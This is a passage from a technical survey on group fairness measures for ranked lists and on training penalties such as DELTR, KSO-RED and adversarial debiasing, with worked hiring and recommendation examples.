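| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 7, 8, 9 | both from B |
| 2 | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | both from A |
| 3 | 7, 8, 9 | 4, 5, 6 | both from A |

Group A gets four of the six places and group B gets two, because B's highest scores are all for user 1, whose list has only two places. An item's position depends on how its score compares with the other scores in the same list, which the overall distributions don't capture. But within a single long list, identical distributions put the groups at similar positions.

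Equal average scores guarantee even less. Suppose the three men in the six-applicant example score 0.90, 0.40 and 0.30, and the women 0.60, 0.55 and 0.45. Both groups average 0.533, and sorting by score gives the order man, woman, woman, woman, man, man.

### Five measures and one list

The table applies the measures to that order, with the scores just given.

| Measure | Women | Men | Group ahead |
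| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average exposure, logarithmic discount | 0.521 | 0.581 | men |
| Average exposure, readers continue with probability 0.8 | 0.651 | 0.579 | women |
| Cross-group pairs won | 6 | 3 | women |
| Mean rank | 3 | 4 | women |
| Reach the top 1 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | men |
| Reach the top 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | neither |
| Reach the top 4 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | women |
| Average score | 0.533 | 0.533 | neither |

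In training on this list, a penalty on the exposure gap would favour moving women up, a penalty on lost pairs would favour moving men up, and a penalty on the difference in average scores would have no effect. The order man, woman, woman, man, woman, man splits the nine pairs 5 to 4, as evenly as possible, but raises the exposure gap from 0.060 to 0.090.

The right measure depends on how readers use the list. The men are ahead if the employer calls only the first candidate, but if the employer interviews the first four, the men's selection rate is a third of the women's.

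### One list or many

Per-query parity requires parity within each ranked list, while pooled parity requires it only over many lists together. Suppose an employer advertises two jobs, with three men and three women applying for each, and one list ranks all the men first while the other ranks all the women first. The exposure gaps are −0.319 and +0.319, so the pooled gap is 0. Averaging the absolute gaps instead gives 0.319, the largest value possible for lists of three men and three women.

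Pooling exposure over several rankings makes parity easier to reach. Raj and Ekstrand observe that fair exposure is often impossible in a single ranking, because attention falls more steeply than relevance down the list, and that measuring exposure over a sequence of rankings avoids this problem. Pooling also lets the ranker order each list by relevance, as long as the gaps in exposure between groups cancel across lists.

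But gaps that cancel across queries can still be objectionable. If men rank first for well-paid jobs and women for badly paid ones, pooled exposure is equal. A woman who ranks last for an engineering job gains nothing from another woman's first place for a different job. Zhu and colleagues deliberately measure RSP across the whole system, so a system with a good RSP can still show some users items from a single group. For hiring, per-query parity fits the usual complaint better, because each applicant competes within one list.

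Selection rates can also be equal in every list but unequal overall. Suppose eight men and two women apply for an engineering job, and the employer interviews four men and one woman. For a nursing job, 80 women and 20 men apply, and the employer interviews four women and one man. Men and women have equal selection rates within each job, 50% for engineering and 5% for nursing. Over both jobs, 18% of men (5 of 28) but only 6% of women (5 of 82) get an interview, because women mostly applied for the job with more competition. This gives an RSP@5 of 0.49. Pairwise parity avoids this problem if it compares only people in the same list, because groups that split the pairs evenly in every list also split the total evenly.

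### Small groups and long lists

Most measures depend on list length and group size, even when the order is equally unfair. If one of two equal groups ranks entirely above the other, the exposure gap is 0.319 in a list of 6, 0.205 in a list of 20 and 0.097 in a list of 100. A penalty summed over queries of different lengths therefore weights the short ones most heavily. Schumacher and colleagues found the same dependence in every measure they plotted, using lists of 20 to 500 people, and advise against comparing values across lists. PSP, which they analysed separately, always ranges from −1 to 1.

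The distortion is worst for small minorities. Take a list of 100 people with 10 women.

| Measure | All ten women last | All ten women first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure gap | −0.064 | +0.272 |
| rND, cut-offs 10, 20, 30, … | 0.36 | 1 |
| PSP | −1 | 1 |

Putting all ten women at the bottom of the list produces an exposure gap about a quarter as large as putting them all at the top, because the discount is nearly flat at the bottom and moving from the middle to the end loses little exposure. Random shuffles of this list produce gaps with a standard deviation of about 0.036. The gap with all the women last is therefore less than two standard deviations from zero, although a random shuffle has less than a one in a trillion chance of putting them there. A penalty on the exposure gap would only weakly discourage excluding a small minority, which is when an intervention may matter most.

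Counting only the top k is no more reliable. About a third of random shuffles put no women in the top 10, which gives an RSP@10 of 1, the maximum for two groups.

### Studies that compare the measures

Kuhlman, Gerych and Rundensteiner (2021), in *Measuring Group Advantage*, argue that the choice of measure often matters little. They consider rankings in which the protected group's chance of filling a position either falls steadily or rises steadily from top to bottom. For these rankings, they prove that rND, rKL, rRD, an exposure measure and a pairwise measure are all lowest when every position is equally open to everyone. They also prove that all of these except the pairwise measure rise and fall together as one group's advantage changes, and in simulations the pairwise measure did too. Under these conditions, training a ranker to reduce one measure would also reduce the others.

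They found an exception that agrees with the calculation above. In simulated lists where a 20% minority was completely disadvantaged, rND, rKL and the exposure measure gave scores of around 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1, and only the pairwise measure gave 1.

The six-applicant example breaks the assumption, because men hold the first place and the last two. In her dissertation, Kuhlman tested similar lists, where the other group holds all the top places but the protected group does better further down. She concluded that the measures can give different results when the assumption is relaxed.

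Kuhlman and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether real rankings meet the assumption. They fit the closest steadily rising or falling curve to the protected group's share at each position, and check whether the data differ significantly from it. They tried the test on about 90 experts' weekly rankings of the top ten American football quarterbacks, treating the league's two conferences as groups. The rankings passed in 10 of the 15 weeks. Passing means only that the test detected no clear departure from the assumption, so a small sample can easily pass even when the assumption is false.

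Raj and Ekstrand compared measures on real systems. They used search systems entered in a competition on fair ranking of scholarly articles (14 systems in one experiment, 23 in another and 5 in a third) and grouped articles by the economic development of their authors' countries. They also ran four book recommenders on data from the website Goodreads, with female authors as the protected group. The order of the systems from fairest to least fair differed substantially between measures, and measures that agreed in one experiment often disagreed in the next. The two findings are compatible because Kuhlman and colleagues study one steady kind of advantage, while Raj and Ekstrand include merit-based measures and real lists with missing data.

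They also left the prefix measures out of the experiments because missing group labels and unusual lists kept breaking them, and found that ratios became infinite when a search returned nobody from one group. For parity over many rankings, they recommend the sum of the groups' squared exposures, which also works when group membership is uncertain. This sum is lowest when every group gets the same total exposure, regardless of size. In a list with 10 women and 90 men, it therefore favours giving the women half of all attention, a much stronger requirement than equal average exposure. *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results* (2022), the published version of their work, adds an analysis of how sensitive the measures are to such design choices.

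Schumacher and colleagues took a third approach in a January 2025 journal paper, checking eleven measures against thirteen desirable properties. The prefix measures met only one property, having a fixed range. The exposure gap failed only three of the properties that apply to it: its extreme values change with the length of the list, change with the sizes of the groups, and are equally far from zero only when the groups are the same size. PSP met every applicable property except giving more weight to the top of the list. Some of the properties are debatable. One requires the score to improve whenever a protected person overtakes an equally relevant person from the other group, but a designer who wants parity would not count this as an improvement if the protected group were already ahead.

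| Measure | Range | Value at parity | Shows which group is behind | Top counts more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rND, rKL | 0 to 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| NDKL | 0 upwards, no fixed maximum | 0 | no | yes |
| Exposure gap | −1 to 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Exposure ratio | 0 upwards, no limit | 1 | yes | yes |
| PSP | −1 to 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| RSP@k | 0 to √(G − 1) | 0 | no | only through the choice of k |

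For training, Kuhlman and colleagues suggest an exposure measure when the designer knows how attention falls with position, or rKL because it is smooth. For auditing, they prefer the pairwise measure, especially if the protected group is a minority. A designer can combine these suggestions by training on exposure and then checking the pairwise measure, which would reveal the exclusion of a minority group that the exposure gap understates. *FairRankTune* (Cachel and Rundensteiner, 2023) provides a software toolkit with ready-made versions of several measures, so calculating more than one takes little extra work.

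### Tests in place of gaps

Recent proposals question using a raw gap, because chance alone produces gaps in short lists. *hyperFA\*IR* compares the number of protected people in the top k with the number that random draws from the same pool would produce. For the six applicants sorted by relevance, the chance that three random draws would all be men is 5%. An older test gives 12.5%, because it assumes that the chance of drawing a man stays at one half, even though each man drawn leaves fewer men in the pool. The two tests diverge once the top k is more than about a tenth of the pool, which is common in hiring.

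In the example order, two of the top three are women, and a random draw would give at least that many women half the time. The difference is therefore not statistically significant, even though the raw selection rates differ by a factor of two. The test has little power with so few people, while in a list of several thousand even trivial gaps become significant. It also doesn't measure how much attention a group has lost.

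Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, similarly argues against comparing a single number with a fixed threshold. Groups defined by several traits, such as older women from one ethnic minority, are often so small that ordinary variation produces false positives. The same threshold can also miss real gaps in large groups. Ferrara's method uses a conventional test for large groups and Bayesian inference for small ones, and reports the smallest gap detectable with the data.

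Ferrara also proposes CONDOR, a test for auditors who can see a ranking but not the scoring function behind it. From both the ranking and the group labels, it removes whatever legitimate features, such as education, can explain, and then tests for any remaining association. A ranking can pass even if one group is far below the other, as long as education explains the whole difference. CONDOR is therefore closer to a merit-based standard than to parity, and an auditor who believes past discrimination shaped the education records would have reason to reject its result.

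Older measures are still used alongside the tests. Pelegrina and Pelissari (2026), in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*, rank people by several criteria whose relative importance is uncertain. Their method simulates many rankings with different weights for the criteria and gives the fairer ones more influence on the final order. They measure fairness by the difference in top-k selection rates, rKL and NDKL.

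## Penalising differences in scores and selection rates

To train a ranker towards parity, designers add a measure of unfairness to the loss that training minimises:

total loss = L(s) + λ × U(s)

L(s) is the ordinary ranking loss of the scoring function s, U(s) is its unfairness on the training data, and λ is the penalty weight. Setting λ = 0 gives the usual ranker. A larger λ reduces unfairness but worsens the fit to the labels.

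The easiest choice for U is a difference between the groups' scores, because scores change smoothly during training while positions change in jumps. In the six-applicant list sorted by relevance, raising one woman's score by 0.003 narrows the gap between the groups' average scores by 0.001 but doesn't change the ranking. Each training step follows the gradient, or rate of change, which is therefore nonzero here for a penalty on scores but zero for a penalty on positions.

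To see how a score penalty affects the order, suppose the model can shift each group's scores by a constant. The men's scores in that list average 0.81 and the women's 0.78. Let L be the mean squared difference between scores and relevances, and U the squared gap between the two averages. Lowering every man's score by x and raising every woman's by x adds x² to L and leaves a gap of 0.03 − 2x. Minimising L + λU therefore means minimising x² + λ(0.03 − 2x)², which gives a gap of 0.03/(1 + 4λ).

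| λ | Gap in average scores | Order (M = man, W = woman) | Exposure gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.030 | M M M W W W | −0.319 |
| 0.1 | 0.021 | M M M W W W | −0.319 |
| 0.25 | 0.015 | M M W M W W | −0.273 |
| 1 | 0.006 | M W M W M W | −0.156 |
| 10 | 0.001 | M W M W M W | −0.156 |

At λ = 0.1 the score gap is 29% narrower, but the ranking is unchanged. The first woman overtakes a man only when the gap falls below 0.02, which is the distance between the best and worst score within each group. Above λ = 0.5 the order no longer changes, because the men's average is always slightly higher than the women's.

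### Group-blind prototypes

Yang and Stoyanovich tried a parity penalty in 2016, in the paper that introduced rND, rKL and rRD. They adapted a method that Richard Zemel and others had designed for fair classification. It describes each person by their resemblance to a few prototypes, or typical profiles (ten in this case). A person belongs to each prototype with some probability, and the predicted score depends only on these probabilities. Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

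L = A_x L_x + A_y L_y + A_z L_z

L_x measures how badly the prototypes reproduce the person's original attributes. L_y is the average difference between true and predicted scores. L_z is the parity penalty, which grows as the two groups' average prototype memberships diverge. Its weight, A_z, corresponds to λ.

Yang and Stoyanovich tracked the new prefix measures during training but did not include them in the objective. They also tried versions of L_y based on positions, such as the average difference in rank, but said that understanding how training converged with these versions would take more work.

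Their preliminary test used German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, and treated the 15% who were younger than 25 as the protected group. Unfairness fell to a low level on every measure. The predicted scores were close to the true ones when the true score was the sum of all the attributes, but differed considerably when it was the credit amount alone. Compressing the data into ten prototypes may preserve a sum of many attributes better than a single attribute.

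Two groups can have the same average membership in each prototype and still receive unequal exposure. Suppose there are two prototypes with scores of 1 and 0, and each person's score is the average of the two, weighted by membership. Two women belong half to each prototype, so both score 0.5. One man belongs entirely to the first prototype and scores 1, and another belongs entirely to the second and scores 0. Both groups have an average membership of one half in each prototype, so the parity penalty is 0. But the ranking is man, woman, woman, man, which gives the men an average exposure of 0.715 and the women 0.565.

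### Recommendation independence

Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2013), in *Efficiency Improvement of Neutrality-Enhanced Recommendation*, applied a penalty directly to predicted ratings. They wanted to counter the "filter bubble", a term coined by Eli Pariser, who had noticed conservatives disappearing from Facebook's friend recommendations because he more often chose progressives. In their system, the user names a viewpoint V, such as a friend's politics or a film's release year, and the predicted rating R should not depend on it:

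Pr[R | V] = Pr[R]

This condition is now called recommendation independence. If V is a demographic group, the condition is parity of scores between groups. Kamishima and colleagues expected it to lower accuracy because it prevents the recommender from using some of its information.

Their original penalty was mutual information, which measures how much knowing the group tells you about the score:

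I(R; V) = Σ_v ∫ Pr[r, v] log(Pr[r | v] / Pr[r]) dr

The mutual information between score and group is 0 exactly when the scores are independent of the group. But computing it requires the whole distribution of scores in each group, which has to be estimated from the model's predictions. The researchers first used a histogram, which has the same problem as ranks. In the previous section's example of equal averages, the men score 0.90, 0.40 and 0.30 and the women 0.60, 0.55 and 0.45. With two bins that meet at 0.5, the mutual information is 0.08 bits. Raising the last woman's score from 0.45 to 0.49 doesn't change the mutual information, but raising the score to 0.51 makes it jump to 0.46 bits.

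Fitting a normal curve to each group's scores removes the jumps but still gives no simple formula for the gradient. The team therefore used a gradient-free optimisation method, which failed to process a dataset of 100,000 records in several days. A penalty with a simple gradient took minutes.

The simplest such penalty, which Zhu and colleagues use as a baseline, is the squared difference between the two groups' average scores, the U of the calculation above. It ignores how widely each group's scores are spread, so it is 0 in the histogram example. It also depends on the scale of the scores, so dividing every score by ten makes it a hundred times smaller without changing the ranking. The ranking loss has to prevent this shrinking, and it does when the scores must match actual ratings, as in the 2013 method.

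Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2018) extended the approach to match variances as well as means, without increasing the computational complexity. One standard measure that combines the two is the Bhattacharyya distance. For two normal distributions with means m₁ and m₂ and variances v₁ and v₂, it is

D = (m₁ − m₂)² / (4(v₁ + v₂)) + ½ ln[(v₁ + v₂) / (2√(v₁v₂))]

D is 0.40 for the histogram example, where the squared difference in means is 0. For the six applicants sorted by relevance, D is 1.69 and the squared difference in means is only 0.0009. This small difference in means is large compared with the spread within each group, which keeps all the men above all the women. Rescaling the scores does not change D.

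Researchers still use mutual information as a penalty. *MIFair*, by Monnier, George and colleagues, applies it to machine-learning models in general, including cases with several overlapping groups.

The 2013 model learns a separate set of parameters for each value of V, so it needs group membership as an input whenever it makes a prediction. That is harmless when V is a film's release year, but in hiring it carries the legal risk already described for such models.

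### Each item as a yes-or-no decision

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness Through Regularization for Learning to Rank*, treat every pair of a query and an item as a separate decision about whether to return the item. The score s(q, d) lies between 0 and 1 and stands for the probability of a yes. A group's average score is therefore its expected selection rate, and the parity penalty is the gap between the two rates:

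Γ = | average of s over group 0 − average of s over group 1 |

The total loss is L + αΓ, where Γ is the penalty and α is its weight. The averages cover all query-item pairs in the training data, or only the relevant pairs for equal opportunity. For equalised odds, the penalty is the mean of two gaps, one among relevant pairs and one among irrelevant pairs.

Suppose two relevant men score 0.9 and 0.7 and an irrelevant man scores 0.2, while one relevant woman scores 0.8 and two irrelevant women score 0.3 and 0.1. The men average 0.6 and the women 0.4, so the parity penalty is 0.2. The relevant men and women both average 0.8 and the irrelevant ones both average 0.2, so the other two penalties are 0. Konstantinov and Lampert suggest the parity penalty when the labels may be biased.

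Their formula uses the absolute gap, whose gradient does not shrink as the gap narrows. In the six-applicant calculation, the squared penalty never quite closes the gap in average scores, but an absolute penalty closes it once λ reaches 0.015.

The models in the experiments score each item with a weighted sum of its features. The parity gap is then the same weighted sum applied to the difference between the groups' average features, so training can shrink the gap by reducing the weight of features on which the groups differ. One experiment ranked scholarly papers, grouped by their authors' seniority, using features that included citation count, which probably differs between the groups. Once trained, the model can score a new paper without knowing its group.

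The selection probability is an interpretation of the score, and the ranker does not select anyone at random. For the six applicants sorted by relevance, the penalty is 0.03, but an employer who interviews the top three would see all of the men and none of the women, so the actual gap in selection rates would be 1.

**Mini-batches.** Large datasets do not fit into memory, so training usually calculates each step from a small random batch of queries. An ordinary loss is a sum over queries, so its average over batches equals the loss on the full data, but this is not true of an absolute gap. If women score 0.2 below men for one query and 0.2 above them for another, the pooled gap is 0, but the average gap over two single-query batches is 0.2. Batches of one query would enforce per-query parity, and larger batches move the goal towards pooled parity. Konstantinov and Lampert saw no harm from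 batches of 100 queries.

A batch can still contain very few members of a small group. In one of their experiments, each batch held 100 questions and about 65 relevant web passages in total, and the smaller group made up 5% of passages. If passages in both groups are equally likely to be relevant, the equal-opportunity penalty at each step uses about three passages from that group.

**Fairness on new queries.** Konstantinov and Lampert also prove a bound on how unfair a ranker can be on data it was not trained on. With probability at least 1 − δ, every selection rule in the family satisfies

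gap on new data ≤ gap on training data + 8√(2[v ln(2eNm/v) + ln(24/δ)] / (NQ²))

N is the number of training queries, m is the number of items per query, and Q is the smaller group's share of the pairs. The VC dimension v measures how flexible the family of rules is, and for a thresholded weighted sum it is the number of features plus one. The margin after the plus sign shrinks roughly as √(log N / N), so quadrupling the number of queries cuts it to slightly more than half. The training gap does not shrink with N, so a ranker with a gap of 0.2 in training may keep it however much data there is.

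Adding items per query does not improve the bound, because the proof allows for all the items in a query to be near-copies of one another. The bound is much worse when one group is small, and with a 5% minority, the same margin takes about 100 times as many queries as with equal groups.

The bound guarantees nothing for datasets of realistic size, because its margin exceeds 1, the largest possible gap. The scholarly data had 652 queries, about seven papers per query and nine features, which gives a margin of about 8.9 at δ = 0.05 even with nearly equal groups. The web data had around a million questions but also 768 features, which gives a margin of about 3.3. With ten parameters and equal groups, reducing the margin to 0.05 would take some 40 million queries. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing which quantities matter than for certifying a particular ranker.

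The bound also applies only to rules that accept or reject each item independently, for instance by comparing its score with a fixed threshold. It therefore does not cover top-k selection, where an item's place depends on the other items' scores.

### An adversary that guesses the group

Zhu and colleagues replace the fixed formula for U with a second model. Their method, Debiased Personalized Ranking (DPR), trains a recommender together with an adversary, a small neural network that receives one predicted score and estimates which group the item belongs to. The adversary learns to guess correctly, and the recommender learns to rank well while making the adversary fail:

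min over the recommender, max over the adversary: L_BPR + α L_adv + β L_KL

L_BPR is the pairwise loss of Bayesian Personalized Ranking, which compares items the user has chosen with items the user has not. L_adv is the log-likelihood that the adversary assigns to the correct groups, and α is the penalty weight. For equal opportunity, the adversary receives only the scores of items the user chose. Training alternates between the recommender and the adversary, usually after the recommender has trained alone for a while.

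The adversary solves the problem that Kamishima and colleagues could not solve in 2013. For a given recommender, the best possible adversary has a log-likelihood equal to the mutual information between scores and groups, minus a constant. With more than two groups, the log-likelihood is the sum of such terms, one for each group. Because neural networks have gradients, training can reduce an estimate of the mutual information without a formula for the score distributions. An imperfect adversary underestimates the mutual information, so training may stop while the scores still reveal the group.

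L_KL is included because groups can have equal score distributions but unequal top-k places, as in the three-user example in the previous section. A pairwise loss such as L_BPR makes this worse because it compares only scores within the same list. Suppose eight men and two women apply for an engineering job, and two men and eight women for a nursing job. In both lists the men's scores average 0.55 and the women's 0.45, so the pooled averages are also 0.55 and 0.45. Adding 0.167 to every nursing applicant's score brings both groups to a pooled average of 0.583 without changing the order of either list or the value of L_BPR. A squared loss would count the shifted scores as errors.

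The extra term blocks this shortcut by pulling each user's scores towards a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. If a user's scores are normal with mean μ and variance σ², the penalty is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

which is 0 only when μ = 0 and σ² = 1. Once every user's scores have the same distribution, the score needed to enter the top k is about the same for everyone. The film data had 1,481 films, so the top 15 are roughly the best 1%, and the cut-off is about 2.3. If the groups' score distributions are also identical, the same share of each group lies above 2.3, and each group has the same chance of reaching the top 15.

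In tests on films, restaurants and products, L_KL reduced the divergence between users' score distributions by 63% to 69%. The adversary reduced the divergence between groups' distributions by 59% to 79%.

The remaining differences can matter because the top of a list depends on a small part of each distribution. Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed scores with variance 1 and means that differ by 0.1. The best adversary would guess the group correctly from the score only 52% of the time. Yet if 1% of the lower-scoring group is above the cut-off, 1.3% of the higher-scoring group is, so members of the higher-scoring group are 30% more likely to be recommended.

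The argument for DPR also assumes that users choose from roughly the same number of items. This is true of a film catalogue but not of job applications. An employer who interviews five of ten applicants has a cut-off of 0 on the normalised scale, and one who interviews five of a hundred has a cut-off of 1.64. Normalising the scores therefore does not remove the gap in interviews when women apply mostly for the job with more applicants, as in the previous section.

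## Penalising unequal exposure during training

A penalty on scores can shrink without changing the ranking, so researchers have also tried to penalise the exposure gap itself. But exposure changes only when the ranking does, so its gradient with respect to the scores is zero almost everywhere. In the six-applicant list sorted by relevance, raising the first woman's score from 0.790 to 0.799 leaves the exposure gap at −0.319. Raising it to 0.801 moves her past the third man and changes the gap to −0.273.

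The usual solution is to replace exposure with something that varies smoothly with the scores. Some methods use the probability that an item comes first, and others use a smooth approximation of its rank.

### DELTR and the top-one probability

Suppose a system picked the first item in a list at random, favouring high scores. Under the softmax rule, item i comes first with probability

P(i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

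where sᵢ is its score. This top-one probability changes a little whenever any score in the list changes. ListNet, a listwise method from 2007, applies the formula to the relevance labels as well as the scores, and measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities with the cross-entropy:

L = −Σ P_label(i) × ln P_score(i)

DELTR adds a parity penalty to this loss. Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo (2018), in *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking*, define a group's exposure as the average top-one probability of its members, multiplied by the discount for first place, which is 1 with base-2 logarithms. If E₀ is the exposure of the non-protected group and E₁ that of the protected group, the full loss for one query is

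L + λ × max(0, E₀ − E₁)²

The squared term is a squared hinge, which is positive when the protected group is behind and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a query has two men, with labels 1.39 and 1.10, and two women, with labels 0.69 and 0. The labels give top-one probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The table compares two lists of scores, the first identical to the labels.

| | Scores equal to the labels | Scores 1.25, 0.69, 1.10, 0.41 |
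| --- | --- | --- |
| Top-one probabilities | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.35, 0.20, 0.30, 0.15 |
| Order | man, man, woman, woman | man, woman, man, woman |
| Cross-entropy L | 1.280 | 1.333 |
| Exposure of men and women | 0.35 and 0.15 | 0.275 and 0.225 |
| Penalty before weighting | 0.2² = 0.040 | 0.05² = 0.0025 |
| Total loss, λ = 1 | 1.320 | 1.336 |
| Total loss, λ = 2 | 1.360 | 1.338 |

The first list has the lower loss at λ = 1, and the second does at λ = 2. Their losses are equal at about λ = 1.42.

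Training adjusts the scores gradually rather than choosing between two fixed lists. The next table shows the scores that minimise the total loss if the model can give each person any score. The last column is the exposure gap defined earlier, with the logarithmic discount for every position.

| λ | Top-one probabilities (men, then women) | Men's lead in average top-one probability | Order | Exposure gap |
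| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.200 | M M W W | −0.350 |
| 1 | 0.36, 0.27, 0.24, 0.12 | 0.137 | M M W W | −0.350 |
| 2 | 0.34, 0.26, 0.27, 0.13 | 0.102 | M W M W | −0.219 |
| 10 | 0.30, 0.23, 0.31, 0.16 | 0.033 | W M M W | +0.150 |

At λ = 1 the men's lead in top-one probability is about a third smaller, but the ranking is unchanged. DELTR therefore shares a weakness with penalties on average scores, because training can reduce the penalty by bringing the scores closer together without changing the order.

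### How rough the top-one approximation is

The top-one probability ignores every position after the first. It also depends on the scale of the scores, which positions do not. For the six applicants, with scores from 0.82 down to 0.77, the men's lead in average top-one probability is only 0.005, although they fill the top three places. Multiplying the scores by 100 keeps the order the same but raises the lead to 0.302. The ListNet ranking loss limits this effect because it also compares the spread of the scores with the spread of the labels.

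A penalty on the difference between groups' average top-one probabilities can be zero even when most of one group ranks below the other, because one person can raise a group's average. Suppose a list has 50 men and 50 women. One woman has a top-one probability of 0.5, the other women have almost none, and each man has 0.01. Both groups average 0.01, so the penalty is 0, but sorting by score puts one woman first and the other 49 below all the men. With the logarithmic discount, average exposure is 0.177 for the women and 0.241 for the men. This gap is two-thirds as large as it would be if all the women ranked below all the men.

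The gradient is also largest for people already near the top, because the penalty pushes up each woman's score in proportion to her top-one probability. With the six scores multiplied by 100, the first woman gets about seven times as strong a push as the third. This suits a recruiter who reads only the first few names, but it does little for people further down.

Top-one probabilities shrink as lists grow, so the penalty needs a very large weight. In a list of 200, the average top-one probability is 0.005. An exposure gap of that size adds 0.000025 to the loss before weighting, while the cross-entropy is about 5. Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo used weights of 20,000 and 200,000 on lists of this length.

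### What the one-sided penalty implies

*FAIRSEARCH* (Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues, 2019), which presents an open-source version of DELTR, illustrates the one-sidedness of DELTR's penalty with 50 artificial items. Each item has only a score and a group label, and the two groups' scores do not overlap. When the protected items have the lower scores, raising λ narrows the exposure gap. When they have the higher scores, DELTR ranks exactly as ListNet would.

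Since the model in this example is a weighted sum of two features, it can narrow the gap only by giving every protected item a fixed bonus or by reducing the weight on the score, which flattens the probabilities without changing the order. A fixed bonus for group membership is the kind of score adjustment that Title VII forbids for employment tests.

Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo argue that the hinge rules out reverse discrimination, because the protected group can never become over-represented, however large λ is. That is true of top-one exposure on the training lists, but not of actual positions. In the last row of the table above, the women already lead by 0.150 in real exposure, yet the penalty is still positive and still raises their scores. (With two men and two women, 0.150 is the smallest gap that any fixed order can have.)

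The hinge also applies to each query separately. If women get 0.1 less exposure than men in one list and 0.1 more in another, it penalises only the first list. Closing that gap leaves women with more exposure than men across the two lists combined.

The designer also has to know in advance which group needs protection. One DELTR experiment searched for experts among people who had written to the World Wide Web Consortium's mailing lists. Women were 10.5% of the candidates and 13.9% of the experts. The researchers introduced bias by placing male experts above equally qualified female experts in the training lists, and ordinary ListNet training then put all the women at the bottom. *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* (Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues, 2019) used data from the same source, with candidates labelled only as experts or non-experts, and its unconstrained model often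 ranked women above men. A DELTR penalty protecting women would probably have done little there, and a two-sided penalty would have moved women down.

### Smooth approximations of rank

An item's rank is the number of items, including itself, whose scores are at least as high as its own. Each comparison counts as 0 or 1, so the rank jumps when two scores cross. A smooth rank replaces each comparison with a continuous function of the score difference.

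*Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* uses two such functions in KSO-RED, a 2025 method that penalises unequal exposure only among the top K items. For ranking quality, it can use the squared hinge, which is (x + c)² when x + c is positive and 0 otherwise. Here x is the other item's score minus the item's own, and c is a margin. For exposure, it uses exp(x). The table applies both functions to three items, with c = 1.

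| Score | True rank | Smooth rank, squared hinge | Smooth rank, exponential | 1 ÷ exponential rank | Logarithmic discount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.74 | 0.574 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 3.25 | 2.87 | 0.348 | 0.631 |
| 0 | 3 | 16.25 | 12.87 | 0.078 | 0.5 |

Both functions preserve the order but exaggerate the rank of an item that is far behind. Putting the squared-hinge rank into the formula for NDCG gives a smooth ranking loss:

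L = −(1/Z) × Σ (2^yᵢ − 1) / log(1 + smooth rank of i)

where yᵢ is the relevance label and Z is the normalising constant. With a margin of at least 1, the smooth rank is never better than the true rank, so the loss never overstates NDCG.

The reciprocal of the exponential rank is the softmax formula, so KSO-RED measures an item's exposure the same way as DELTR. This interpretation makes the softmax a less arbitrary proxy for exposure, but it still implies that attention falls much faster than under the logarithmic discount.

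### Limiting the penalty to the top K

KSO-RED counts an item's exposure only if the item is in the top K. For each query, the penalty is half the squared difference between the two groups' averages:

U = ½ × [average of ψ(sᵢ − t) × eᵢ over group a − average of ψ(sᵢ − t) × eᵢ over group b]²

eᵢ is the softmax exposure, and t is the score an item must exceed to be in the top K. (The paper calls this threshold λ_q(w), but it has nothing to do with the penalty weight.) ψ is a smooth switch, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(−x)), that rises from 0 to 1 as the score passes the threshold. Unlike DELTR's hinge, this penalty is two-sided.

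Sorting every list at every training step to find t would be slow. KSO-RED instead treats t as the solution of a small minimisation problem for each query with N items:

minimise over t: (K + ε)/N × t + (1/N) × Σ max(0, sᵢ − t), with ε between 0 and 1

Raising t slightly increases the first term at a rate of K + ε and reduces the second at a rate of one for each item above t. The total therefore falls as t rises while at least K + 1 items are above it, and grows once only K are left. The minimum is at the (K + 1)-th highest score. With scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0 and K = 1, the threshold is 1.5, and only the first item exceeds it.

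This function has sharp corners, so the researchers smooth them and add a small quadratic term, which makes the threshold move smoothly as the model changes. An older approach uses one smooth approximation for the rank and another for the test of whether that rank is at most K, which adds two errors. Using a threshold avoids the error in the rank, but smoothing the minimisation introduces a small error.

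The switch can be very soft. In the three-item example, a plain sigmoid gives the items weights of 0.62, 0.50 and 0.18, where an exact top-1 rule would give 1, 0 and 0. For the six applicants with K = 3, the weights range only from 0.495 to 0.507, so the penalty weights the top three almost the same as the rest. The penalty focuses on the top K only if the scores are well spread out or the sigmoid is much steeper.

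### Training KSO-RED on samples

Each training step uses a random sample of queries and items, which distorts a squared gap much as it distorts Konstantinov and Lampert's absolute gap. If the true gap is 0 but small samples give estimates of +0.1 or −0.1 equally often, the squared gap averages 0.01, and the loss penalises unfairness that does not exist.

KSO-RED reduces this error with moving averages. For every query, it stores running estimates of the two groups' exposure totals and of the softmax denominator, and updates them whenever the query comes up:

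new estimate = a × value from the current sample + (1 − a) × old estimate

With a = 0.2, an old estimate of 0.50 and a sampled value of 0.80 give a new estimate of 0.56. The method similarly stores a smooth rank for each query–item pair, and it moves each threshold one small step at a time. It samples from each group separately, so every sample that includes the query also includes items from small groups. This avoids one of the problems Konstantinov and Lampert's penalty has with small groups.

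The paper states a convergence theorem, adapted from earlier work on NDCG. After a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁴, the expected squared size of the gradient is at most ε², where ε is now the desired precision. Making the gradient half as large can therefore take 16 times as many steps. The theorem assumes that:

- the scores are bounded;
- the scores and their first and second derivatives change at limited rates as the model's parameters change;
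- the random gradient estimates have limited variance;
- the step sizes and averaging rates have suitable values.

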